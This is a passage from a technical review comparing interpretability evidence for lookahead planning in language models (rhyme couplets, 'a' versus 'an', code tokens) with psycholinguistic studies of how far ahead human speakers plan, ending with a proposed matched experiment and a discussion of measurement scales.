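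When they patched every layer at once, the largest models in each family and the next-largest Gemma produced the new rhyme this often:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which patching the line break clearly changed the rhyme. Single-layer patches at the line break had the largest effect in layer 33, where the model produced the new rhyme at a rate of 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Patches at the last word worked well in the early layers but lost most of their effect around layer 30, just as patches at the line break began to work. The rhyme information that the model uses therefore seems to move from the last word to the line break at about that depth. Probes could read rhyme information from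 the line breaks of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but these models made almost no use of it.

The researchers also looked for the attention heads that move the information, ranking heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word. Replacing the output of the top one, two or three heads at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing the output of the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

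They then traced the route more strictly. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's hidden state replaced and saved what the five heads wrote to the line break. They then inserted those five outputs into a run with no other changes. The model produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the best rate from replacing the whole hidden state in one layer (63%). Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

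Maar and colleagues studied the next part of the route, from the end of the first line to the words of the second, in Gemma2 9B. In the brick couplet, they compared the model's scores for the first tokens of "sun and rain" and "every trick". Without steering, "sun" scored 2.6 points lower than "every", and with steering it scored 5.48 points higher. When they left the model unsteered but gave two attention heads the outputs they would have had under steering, "sun" scored 4.61 points higher. The two heads therefore accounted for

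$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 89\%$$

of the effect. In three other couplets they accounted for 59%, 66% and 93%. Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the choice of word only towards its end. This fits planning over a short phrase better than planning a whole line in advance.

### Looking for one particular later word

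Knowing the rhyme family does not identify the exact word. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, required a representation of a specific token. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's output from the output itself rather than from the layer's input.

A feature has to meet two criteria to count as planning. The first, future-token encoding, is that the later token must be among the tokens the feature's direction promotes most. The second, precursor influence, is that subtracting a multiple of that direction at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the later one, and remove the later token from the output. If a feature affects the later token only at the position just before it, the researchers call that improvisation.

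The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No set of features met both criteria. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined with features for speech sounds and for compulsion, as in "had to". The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku.

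These criteria exclude a model that represents the sound of "grab it" but has not selected "rabbit" or "habit". They also exclude a model that has prepared "Austin" after "The capital of Texas", because removing "Austin" would not change the next word, "is".

The researchers also tested 60 short Python tasks that the model could solve. They could label only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They excluded cases where the later token already appeared in the prompt or where steering reduced the output to nonsense.

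In one task the model had to sort pairs by their second element. After `sorted(marks`, it normally writes `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model chose the comma, eight tokens earlier. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket and left out the sorting rule. That looks like planning, because the comma is useful only if the model is going to add a rule. In another task, the model was about to write `digits.sort()`, and suppressing "sort" stopped it from writing "digits". Here the planned token was only two places ahead.

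### Why the verdicts differ

The studies differ in what they changed and what they counted as planning, as well as in the models they used:

| Study | Models | Where they intervened | What counted as planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Features for a word affect the ending and earlier words | Plans forward and backward in some poems |
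| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B–32B | Last word or line break | Steering changes the rhyme, and the line leads to it without the first line | All plan, small ones less |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 open models, 0.6B–70B | Last word and line break | Patching redirects the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site at the line break |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | End of the first line | Steering changes the rhyme, and the new line makes that rhyme more likely | Forward planning in larger models, no strong evidence of backward planning |
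| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier position | A feature for a specific later token also shapes the tokens before it | Improvises the couplet, does both in code |
| Jacopin | Four open models, 0.6B–2.6B | Mainly the line break | A change at the line break redirects the rhyme | No plan found |

Maar and colleagues and *Where's the Plan?* differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Both found that changing the last word's hidden state redirects the rhyme in most models, and that the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3 or Llama-3. Maar and colleagues accept the last word as a place where a model can hold a plan. *Where's the Plan?* looks for a planning site at the line break and describes the models other than Gemma-3-27B as relying on the rhyme word throughout. Under its own definition, the last word would often count as a planning site too, since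 patching it redirects the output.

The two studies of Gemma-2-2B agree more directly, since neither found a plan for a rhyme. The results on backward planning in Qwen-3 do conflict, but the two versions of the regeneration test differ enough that both results could be right.

### Has the plan changed, or what the model read?

Suppose a researcher replaced "fright" with "fear" in the prompt. The model would probably end its line with a word like "appear", but this would not be evidence of planning. An improvising model would do the same, because it could use "fear" from the prompt to choose a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

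Patching the last word in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, because after one or two layers the hidden state at that word still mostly identifies the word itself. Four of the five successful patches that *Where's the Plan?* prints as examples were in layers 0 to 2, and steering at the last word also worked best in earlier layers. These interventions show that the model uses the last word to choose its rhyme, but not that it has already chosen the rhyme at that word. The steering result for all 23 models is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the regeneration test supports it.

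The regeneration test helps because misreading "fright" as "fear" would explain a new ending but not why the words before the ending suit it. However, the test doesn't show that the model had already planned the ending at the last word of the first line. The model could have kept only the sound of "fear" at that point and chosen "appear" while writing the second line.

A change at the line break is better evidence because the line break is the same token in both prompts, so patching it doesn't replace the word the model read. But patching may replace a copy of that word's sound, since the five heads in Gemma-3-27B bring information from the last word to the line break. The model might then use that copy later to produce a rhyme, in which case the line break would hold information about the first line's sound rather than a choice of ending.

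Maar and colleagues made an observation without steering that makes passive copying of the rhyme less likely, at least in Gemma2 9B. They found a feature in that model that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets, the feature was also active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second. Both lines end in such a word, so automatic copying should have activated the feature both times. The model apparently carries the rhyme forward when another line has to match it. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks, which fits the failure to steer Llama there.

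To separate a planned word from a remembered sound, researchers can try to change the word while keeping the rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" led to "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it", so the model's information about the first line's ending can't explain the change. Maar and colleagues similarly steered between "light" and "night" at the line break, after a first line that ended in "tight". This changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhyme families could.

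The result for Gemma3 27B suggests that its hidden state at the line break represents more than a sound. However, the vector was calculated from couplets whose first lines strongly suggested one of the two words, so it may have shifted the poem's topic towards darkness or brightness. The experiment also used only one first line, with 500 samples.

The same problem affects one of the programming examples. The task was to "find the nth tetrahedral number", and Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to a feature at the word "find", in the model's first layer. But at "find", the model had not yet read what to find, so it could not have planned that formula there. Suppressing the feature may have changed how the model understood the task, which then led it to write a different program. The paper's appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1", which already appears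 in the prompt, so the example might belong among the cases the researchers excluded. A feature can evidently meet both criteria without representing a plan. The sorting example is more convincing because the feature for "1" became relevant after the model had read the whole task.

### Unnaturally strong steering

A strong enough intervention can make a model write almost anything, so a dramatic change in the text may be weak evidence of what the model does by itself. Nainani and colleagues subtracted feature directions at strengths of 60 to 100. In one case the program broke down into rows of quotation marks, and in another the model repeated "the" over and over. These strengths can't be compared directly with the 1.5 in the mean-difference formula, because they multiply different quantities.

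Jacopin found that an intervention can strongly affect the text without changing the planned word. He added a feature for a word such as "around" at the line break and suppressed features for the natural rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the original rhyme.

Counting such lines takes care because one that starts and ends with "around" would count as a successful change of rhyme. By that measure, the new rhyme appeared in 38 of 720 lines with steering and 21 without. When Jacopin excluded lines containing the added word, the counts were 0 with steering and 20 without.

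He also objects to using the same multiplier for every model. In his repetition of the mean-difference method, the vector was 4.0 units long in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying both by 1.5 produces changes of very different sizes. But if Gemma's hidden states are also larger, the two changes may be equally large relative to those states. In every model, the multiplier means 1.5 times the average difference between two sets of lines. It is uncertain whether that difference has a comparable effect on different models, so the steering scores are a poor basis for ranking them.

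Patching doesn't require choosing a strength, because the inserted state is one the model produced. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced the whole hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the preceding rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original and inserted states differed, so the line break did contain some information about the rhyme word, but changing it had no reliable effect on the rhyme. The test used neither features nor a chosen strength, so these can't explain the null result. Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than refuted, partly because larger models may behave differently.

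Patching can give the model a combination of hidden states that no ordinary text would produce, such as a line break from the "fear" poem with a last word from the "fright" poem. *Where's the Plan?* acknowledges that the line break may influence the rhyme only when researchers patch the hidden state there.

An intervention that improves the output is less likely to have worked by random damage. On the tetrahedral task, the base version of Gemma-2-2B, without instruction training, wrote a wrong formula. Some of its features promoted the "2" in the correct formula, and others promoted a minus sign from the wrong one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, although this is only one example.

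### Backup routes

A model may have more than one way to reach the same rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma3 27B by preventing later positions from attending to the end of the first line. When they blocked only the last word or only the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they blocked both, although its regeneration scores were highest when they blocked neither.

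Gemma3 27B doesn't need the line break to rhyme, even though patching the line break can redirect its rhyme. The drop in regeneration scores suggests that the model also uses the line break in normal operation, which partly answers the concern about inserted states.

Backup routes make null results harder to interpret. Patching the line break in Qwen3-32B leaves the model able to attend to the original last word, "fright". If the two positions carry different rhymes, the last word may determine the rhyme even if the line break normally contributes. To check this, researchers could block attention to the last word and then patch the line break. If the rhyme changed, the model can use the line break in a way that the original patch failed to reveal.

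Changing one of several attention heads that carry the same information may also have no visible effect, which could be why patches in Gemma-3-27B began to work only when the researchers changed five heads together.

### Small sets of prompts

The patching study used only five pairs of prompts. In layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so 63% is a rough estimate of the rate for other couplets. Choosing the layer with the highest rate may also have inflated this estimate, but patching all layers together gave a similar rate of 67%.

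The difference between models is better supported than the exact rate. *Where's the Plan?* repeated the comparison with steering, using ten rhyme schemes and 20 new prompts for each pair of schemes. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but showed no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues used their own prompts and found the same difference between the Gemma3 model and the Qwen3 and Llama models.

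Other findings have less support. The finding about two attention heads in Gemma2 9B is based on four couplets, and the conclusion that Gemma-2-2B improvises "habit" is based on one.

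## One test for both: choosing between "a" and "an"

Experiments on speakers and models rarely use the same task, so even similar results are hard to compare. Choosing between "a" and "an" is a task that both can do. The choice depends on the first sound of the next word, as in "a giraffe" and "an elephant". Spelling usually indicates that sound, but "hour" takes "an" and "university" takes "a". When a noun directly follows the article and the earlier words don't reveal which noun it will be, a speaker or model must already know something about the noun to choose the right form reliably.

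A correct choice is stronger evidence of planning in a model than in a speaker. In ordinary speech, "a" and "an" begin with the same weak vowel, so a speaker can start the article and add the "n" just before the noun. A model writes "an" as a single token, so it has to choose the article before writing any of it. For people, when they start speaking is therefore better evidence than which article they use.

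### A purple elephant

Spalek, Bock and Schriefers (2010), in *A purple giraffe is faster than a purple elephant*, separated the noun from the article by putting a colour between them. The colour then decides which article is correct, but the noun may normally take the other one. With two colours and two animals, there are four possible phrases:

| | "giraffe" (alone takes "a") | "elephant" (alone takes "an") |
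|---|---|---|
| "purple" (takes "a") | a purple giraffe: match | a purple elephant: clash |
| "orange" (takes "an") | an orange giraffe: clash | an orange elephant: match |

Speakers started later when the article in the phrase differed from the one the noun takes by itself, as in "an orange giraffe" (but "a giraffe"). This can't be because elephants are harder to name than giraffes, since "orange" causes a mismatch with "giraffe" and not with "elephant". The same delay occurred with "the", which many English speakers pronounce "thee" before a vowel.

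To say "a purple elephant" correctly, a speaker only has to know how "purple" begins. If she had planned no further than that, the noun should not have affected the article. Spalek and colleagues concluded that a noun automatically activates its own form of the article ("an" for "elephant"), which then competes with the form the next word requires ("a" for "purple"). This must have happened before the speaker said "a", when the noun was still two words away.

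We can be less sure that the speaker had retrieved all the sounds of "elephant". She may have known only that it starts with a vowel, or she may have learned that "elephant" usually follows "an". *Phonologically Driven Variability*, a study of similar articles in French, describes two accounts of how speakers store these articles. Speakers may keep a separate entry for each form, or keep one form and derive the other by a rule. If "a" and "an" have separate entries, "elephant" could plausibly be linked directly to "an", and a speaker could use that link without preparing the rest of the noun's sounds.

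Researchers also disagree about whether articles compete. Spalek and Schriefers, in *Determiner competition in the production of noun phrases*, reported competition in German and Dutch when a noun's plural or diminutive takes a different article from its basic form. But Alario, Ayora and colleagues, in *Grammatical and nongrammatical contributions to closed-class word selection*, asked native speakers of three languages to name pictures while ignoring an article or similar word printed on them. In five experiments, printed words that shared a feature with the correct one, such as gender or number, never slowed people down more than less similar words did. If articles compete as nouns seem to, the more similar words should have slowed people down more.

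This dispute matters less for planning scope than for the theory of how people select articles. Speakers may start "a purple elephant" late because "elephant" takes "an", which interferes with selecting "a", or they may start "a purple giraffe" early because "giraffe" also takes "a". Under both explanations, the noun affects when speakers start the phrase.

The result is more surprising if speakers normally choose the article late. *Representation and selection of determiners with phonological variants* describes this idea for Romance languages, in which the article's pronunciation depends on the next word. When people name a picture with its article, a distractor of a different gender slows them down in Germanic languages but not in Romance ones. The usual explanation is that speakers of Romance languages choose the article later. English articles also depend on the next sound, but a speaker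 who waits for that sound needs to know only how "purple" begins, so the effect of "elephant" suggests that she had prepared more than the article required.

### Qwen-3 and the accountant

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models choose the article to suit a noun they have not yet written. Their inputs described 108 professions and 350 other nouns without naming them, as in "Someone who handles financial records is" for "accountant". Each input began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", to demonstrate the task.

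Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. Recall for "an" is the share of those 105 nouns for which the model predicts "an", and recall for "a" is defined the same way. All the models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had a recall of zero for "an" because they always predicted "a". Recall for "an" rose with size among the mid-sized models and exceeded 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters.

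Some of these apparent errors may be correct, because a model that writes "a" where "an" was expected could be about to continue with "certified accountant" or "bookkeeper". Studies of reading have the same problem, since an unexpected "an" doesn't rule out "kite" when the text could continue with "old kite". *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* found no significant effect of such articles on readers' brain responses, although the same readers clearly reacted to sequences like "an kite". Showing that readers know the rule evidently doesn't show that they use it to anticipate a particular noun.

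Hanna and Ameisen partly checked which noun the models were planning by supplying the article themselves. After the correct article, models with more than 4 billion parameters produced the planned noun over 80% of the time. After the wrong one, the best models still produced it 30 to 40% of the time, writing phrases like "a accountant", because their preference for the noun was strong enough to override the article.

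The attribution graphs showed how the noun could influence the article. At the word "is", Qwen-3 14B had active features for "accountant". These features contributed to features that promote tokens such as "acc", and those in turn contributed to features that promote "an". The "accountant" features also respond to the word in other contexts, so they don't seem to be used only for planning.

To test this route on the whole dataset, the researchers needed a rule for finding such features automatically. They counted any feature active at the last word of the input if it promoted the intended noun or its beginning, or if at least five of its ten most activating texts contained the noun. They then made two changes:

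| Change to the noun's features | Examples | Effect on the probability of the correct article |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Model had chosen correctly | Fell for "an", hardly changed for "a" |
| Multiplied by five | Model had chosen wrongly | Rose sharply for "an", hardly changed for "a" |

This asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the noun only to choose "an". Correct answers with "a" are therefore weak evidence of planning. Boosting worked even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often chose "a" wrongly. Those models had far fewer of the noun's features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so they failed at least partly because they hadn't activated the noun strongly enough.

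As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed the same number of randomly chosen features. Setting these to zero occasionally made the choice of article somewhat worse, but multiplying them didn't improve it. The improvement from boosting the noun's features is therefore better evidence of planning than the damage from removing them, since many kinds of damage can make a model fall back on its default.

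This result could also arise without planning. The output direction of the "accountant" feature might resemble the one for the token "an", perhaps because the two often occur together. Boosting the feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, without the model computing which article fits. To check this, the researchers changed the noun's features again but froze all the other features, which left only the direct effect. Removing the noun's features now harmed the choice of article much less, and boosting them made the choice worse about as often as better. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

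Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the same noun features while models continued children's stories. The models often produced the noun, such as "accountant", but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the features don't promote articles directly. The result also shows how much the effect depends on context.

### Steering the answer and its article

Maar and colleagues used questions instead of descriptions, and tested the same 23 models as in their rhyme experiments. They made ten pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart", and used each pair in both directions, for a total of 20. Each noun had 13 questions for calculating the steering vector and five for testing it. Each pair also had seven neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

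The researchers calculated the steering vectors as they had for rhymes, and added each one at a single token near the end of a new question. They tried the last word, the question mark and the token after the question mark, and reported the best layer and position for each model. The last word usually worked best, but the question mark was best for the Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, and for one Qwen model on the other questions.

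Steering made the models answer with the new noun more often, and the article changed with it. Steering from an "an" noun towards an "a" noun made all the models use "an" less and "a" more. But when a question strongly suggested its original answer, the steered models gave the new noun much less often than models did when asked the questions that noun normally answers. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan for the answer is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one of them isn't enough.

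The experiment shows that a change before the answer affects both words, but it is weaker evidence that the noun determined the article. Every "elephant" question leads to "an" and every "whale" question to "a", so the steering vector may contain a preference for an article as well as a noun. One part of the vector might then produce "a" and another part "whale". Steering from "elephant" to "owl" would be a useful check, because both take "an" and the article should stay the same. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment is more specific, because they changed features they had selected for their connection to the noun.

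### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

"An accountant" may appear so often in a model's training data that the model treats the phrase as one long word. If so, writing "an" would be like writing the first syllable of "accountant", and wouldn't count as choosing a word to suit a later one.

Psychologists have also tested whether people store phrases such as "red car" or build them each time. In *Phrase Frequency Effects in Language Production*, Janssen and Barber found that people started common phrases sooner, which suggested that they retrieve whole phrases from memory. *Effects of phrase and word frequencies in noun phrase production* reports the same effect in Dutch. But people also started phrases such as "de rode schoen" ("the red shoe") sooner when the noun itself was common, so stored phrases can't be the whole explanation. Few people can have said "a purple elephant" often enough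 to store it, so stored phrases are unlikely to explain Spalek and colleagues' result.

Hanna and Ameisen answer the objection for models by testing a different choice, between "is" and "are". After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is 1", whereas any larger remainder needs "are". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single word. They made 360 such examples from the numbers 1 to 9. All the models were good at "are", but when the answer was "is", those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed and the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance. Models with 8 billion parameters or more got every "is" right.

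The small models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". But they didn't use the number early enough to choose the right verb. In models that succeeded, the researchers found features for the number, mainly when it was small. Removing these features made "is" less likely, and boosting them in models that had failed made "is" more likely. As with the articles, the direct effect alone was much weaker.

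This is a good reply to the idea that models only complete stored phrases, but it doesn't prove that "an accountant" isn't stored. The verb may also depend on something less specific than the word "1". A model that has computed that only one dog remains could produce the singular verb from that fact, as a speaker might choose "is" based on the intended message, before finding the words that follow.

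Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma3 27B, using questions whose answer was either 1 or 3. For one question about keys, the correct continuation was "are 3". Steering at the question mark changed the verb to "is" in 93% of answers and the number to "1" in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never changed the number to "1", so the model wasn't simply adjusting the number to fit the new verb. The steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb.

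The keys question was exceptional. On average, steering from 3 towards 1 produced "is" in only 9.4% of answers. If there were ten equally weighted test questions, as the description of the dataset suggests, the keys question alone would account for almost all of that average. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of answers but never changed the number from 1 to 3, as one would expect if the vector carried separate information about the verb and the answer.

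Hanna and Ameisen also ran a test in Chinese, using measure words instead of articles. A measure word goes between a number and a noun, and the choice of measure word depends on the noun, roughly as "loaf" depends on "bread" in "one loaf of bread". In ten sentences, they suppressed the features for one upcoming noun and boosted those for another. The models switched to the new noun's measure word in 20 to 52% of cases, and larger models generally switched more often. But the direct effect accounted for about half of this, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

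The models were less successful in Spanish, where they had to choose "el" or "la" to match an upcoming noun. Recall for "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the few relevant features had little effect. A model that chooses "an" to suit a noun may therefore not have learned a general method of making earlier words fit later ones.

### A similar finding from different evidence

In both people and models, a later word can affect an earlier one over a distance of one or two words. In Spalek and colleagues' experiment, the noun affects how soon the speaker says the article, but she still chooses the form that fits the colour word. In Hanna and Ameisen's, the noun changes which article the model is likely to write. Only the second result counts as backward planning, because the speaker's "elephant" favours "an", which would be wrong before "purple".

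The noun's position also differs, coming two words after the article for the speaker and immediately after it for the model. We don't know from these experiments whether "elephant" would still make a model less certain of "a" if "purple" came in between. We also don't know how long people would take to choose an article for the models' definitions.

### Proposal for a matched experiment

A matched experiment could ask people and models the same questions and have them answer with a colour between the article and the noun. For example, "This animal has a trunk, and someone has painted it purple. What is it?" should lead to "a purple elephant". Maar and colleagues' nouns already include "elephant", "owl" and "arrow", which take "an", and "whale", "shark" and "star", which take "a". The researcher would combine each noun with "purple" and "orange", and use the same examples to teach people and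 models the form of the answer.

For people, $L$ would be the time from the end of the question to the start of the answer. For models, it would be $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct article as a share of the total for "a" and "an". The effect of a clash is then

$$C = \frac{L_{\text{purple elephant}} + L_{\text{orange whale}}}{2} - \frac{L_{\text{purple whale}} + L_{\text{orange elephant}}}{2}$$

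Each colour and each animal appears once on each side, so the effects of a difficult question or a rare colour should cancel out. A positive $C$ would mean that the noun affects the article even though the colour decides which form is correct. A model could show this effect and still nearly always write the right article, for example if it gave "a" a probability of 0.99 before "purple whale" and 0.90 before "purple elephant".

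The researcher could then make the noun more active in both people and the model. People would hear either a distractor that sounds like the noun, such as "element" for "elephant", or an unrelated word. In the model, the researcher would boost either the noun's features or the same number of random features just before the article. If the active noun causes the clash, $C$ should grow more with the similar-sounding word than with the unrelated one, and more with the noun's features than with random ones. Suppressing the noun's features should reduce $C$.

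Some answers should leave out the colour, as in "an elephant". These would show whether a model can choose the article from the noun at all, which the smallest Qwen-3 models apparently can't. If a model passed that test but had a $C$ of zero, it might still have prepared "elephant" before writing "a". The researcher would have to look in the model's hidden states to tell whether the noun was absent or had no effect on the article.

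## Whether the two sets of measurements can be put on one scale

The matched experiment would measure the effect of a clash in milliseconds for people and in log probability for models. If both effects were positive, we could say that the noun influenced the article in both, but not in which of them it had more influence. The same problem affects the other ways of measuring planning scope. The main eight are as follows:

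| Tool | What researchers change or read | Unit | What a positive result shows | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech onset latency | Change the difficulty of a later part, time the first word | Milliseconds | Something about the later part delayed the start | Speakers may have prepared it in parallel |
| Eye movements | Read where the speaker or reader looks | Milliseconds, words or letters | She was taking in the later item | She may have noticed it without looking at it directly |
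| Distractor words | Play a word related to a later one, time the first word | Milliseconds | The later word or its concept was already active | Opposite effects may have cancelled out |
| Brain recordings | Read electrical or magnetic signals | Milliseconds, decoding accuracy | The signal contained information about the word | The signal may be too weak, or a planned word may look different |
| Probes | Read a hidden state | Accuracy at a distance in tokens | Information about the later token was there | It may be in another form or at another position |
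| Attribution graphs | Read how much features contribute to one another | Share of a feature's input | An earlier feature probably contributed to the later word | The transcoder may have no feature for the plan |
| Steering | Add a direction to a hidden state | Percentage of outputs that change | A change at that point can redirect the ending | The direction or strength may be wrong |
| Activation patching | Replace a hidden state with one from another prompt | Percentage of outputs that change | The inserted state can redirect the ending | Another position may carry the same information |

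Psychologists usually keep the words constant and measure the timing. Interpretability researchers measure the words instead, because changing a hidden state can affect what a transformer writes but not how long it computes. An effect that would delay a person's speech therefore has to appear in a model as a different word or probability.

Brain decoders and probes are both scored by accuracy, but their scores aren't directly comparable. Carota and colleagues' classifiers identified the category of a pictured object 37% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Pal and colleagues' best method identified the token after the next one about 48% of the time, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The two methods used different kinds of data and chose from different sets of answers, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the brain contained less information.

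### Tokens, milliseconds and layers

Tokens convert to words fairly well in simple English. In *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, and a line such as "and hoped that dawn would end the night" has eight words. The conversion fails for code. When Gemma-2-2B chose a comma to suit a "1" eight tokens later, most of the tokens in between were brackets, symbols and single letters.

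Counting in words can make human and model results look more alike than they are. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an active "rabbit" feature seven words before it wrote "rabbit". In Konopka's experiment, the dress affected speakers' eye movements before they began to say "The tailor is cutting the long dress", in which "dress" is also the seventh word. But the speakers could see the dress, and Konopka doubts that they had retrieved its name so early. The model was not shown a rabbit, and its feature helped to determine which word ended the line. The seven words therefore measure how far ahead the speakers planned their message, but something closer to how far ahead the model chose its words.

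Converting the distance to time doesn't put the measurements on one scale. A person speaking two or three words a second would need about 2.3 to 3.5 seconds to say seven words, but a model's writing speed depends on its hardware. A faster chip would shorten the time without changing how many words ahead the model plans.

A layer has no fixed equivalent in milliseconds, even though a model goes through its layers in a fixed order, because the number of layers is a design choice. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 and the largest has 48. If one pass through all the layers corresponded to the 600 milliseconds people need to name a picture, a layer would represent 50 milliseconds in the smallest model and 12.5 in the largest.

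Relative depth puts the middle layer at 0.5 in every model, which removes that difference, but it isn't a fixed unit either. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, researchers used models of different sizes to predict the brain activity of people listening to a story. The layer that predicted it best was at a smaller relative depth in larger models.

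A model also runs through its layers again for every token. Its progress through them is progress on the next token, whereas planning scope concerns the tokens after that. Even if we could convert layers to milliseconds exactly, we would learn how long a model takes over one word but still wouldn't know how many words ahead it has prepared.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have something like a speech onset latency, which we could count in tokens. But those tokens are already output, whereas a speaker who pauses before "the arrow" produces no words, so a psychologist has to infer what she did in the pause.

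### Content, memory and averages

In most of the human experiments, a picture, a printed sentence or a sum determines what people say. Psychologists fix the content because they need to know which later word to test. They couldn't choose a distractor for "bag" if the speaker might decide to mention a hat. Interpretability researchers can let a model choose its own ending because they can rerun the same prompt and see what it usually writes.

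This affects what an early signal means. Information about the dress may be in a speaker's head simply because she has looked at it. Information about "rabbit" at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" is harder to explain that way, although the line hints at rabbits. The difference comes from the tasks, though. The inputs in Hanna and Ameisen's article test nearly determine the noun, much as a picture does. Psychologists could also ask people to complete couplets, but they would have to find out each person's ending before choosing a distractor, for instance by having her complete the couplet once and repeat it later.

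Memory is a deeper difference. Whatever a transformer computed at the line break is still available, unchanged, seven words later, whereas a speaker has to keep a prepared word in mind while she says other words. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) argues that people use context selectively because their working memory is limited. Models have no comparable need to be selective, and often predict words better than people can.

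A speaker therefore has a reason, which a model lacks, to put off preparing the second noun. Postponing could be the better strategy for her, in which case a narrow scope would be a sign of good planning. If the picture stays on the screen, she can look at it again, much as a model can access earlier text. This fits Zhao and Yang's suggestion that Meyer found a wider scope because the pictures in her experiment disappeared sooner.

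Finally, psychologists average over people and trials, while many of the model results come from one network and a few prompts. *Where's the Plan?* counts prompt pairs, not generated lines, as independent observations, which leaves only five for its main patching experiment. Twenty lines from one pair are evidence about that pair, much as twenty trials with one speaker are evidence about that speaker. Testing more models helps, but Qwen-3 models of five sizes are less independent than five speakers, since one company trained them in similar ways. Some model results are also averages. The mutual information in *Internal Planning in Language Models* describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the model planned on a particular prompt.

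It is also unclear whether a pass through a large model is more like one person's processing or a population's, a question Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) raise in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. Suppose that in some context nine writers out of ten would put "a" and the tenth would put "an", all without hesitating. A model that had learned from all ten should give "a" a probability of 0.9. If we treated that probability as a measure of hesitation, we would find hesitation in the model that none of the writers felt.

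### Can layers stand in for time?

Without trying to convert layers into milliseconds, Hu and colleagues ask whether the problems that take people longer are also the ones on which a model favours the right answer only in later layers. A model always uses all its layers, but it may start to favour the right answer at an early layer for one problem and only near the last layer for another.

To see this, they used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state after any layer into token probabilities as if it were the last. Asked for the capital of Illinois, people may think of Chicago before Springfield. The model's preference after layer $\ell$ is

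$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{Springfield}) - \log p_\ell(\text{Chicago})$$

The "time to decision" is the layer from which $\Delta_\ell$ stays at zero or above. A negative $\Delta_\ell$ means the model favours the wrong answer, and the "change of mind" is how far $\Delta_\ell$ falls below zero before that layer. If $\Delta_\ell$ falls to −2 in the middle layers and ends at 1, the change of mind is 2.

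In 18 language models, both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, although the change-of-mind measure didn't follow this pattern for logical arguments or gender stereotypes. When the question was about a capital like Springfield, OLMo-2 13B first favoured the tempting city and then the right one. The much smaller GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout. Hu and colleagues compared such measures with people's accuracy, response times and corrections, such as backspaces while typing a capital's name. In many cases, measures taken across the layers improved the predictions beyond what the model's final probabilities achieved. In many others, they explained almost none of the variation. Larger models weren't always closer to people.

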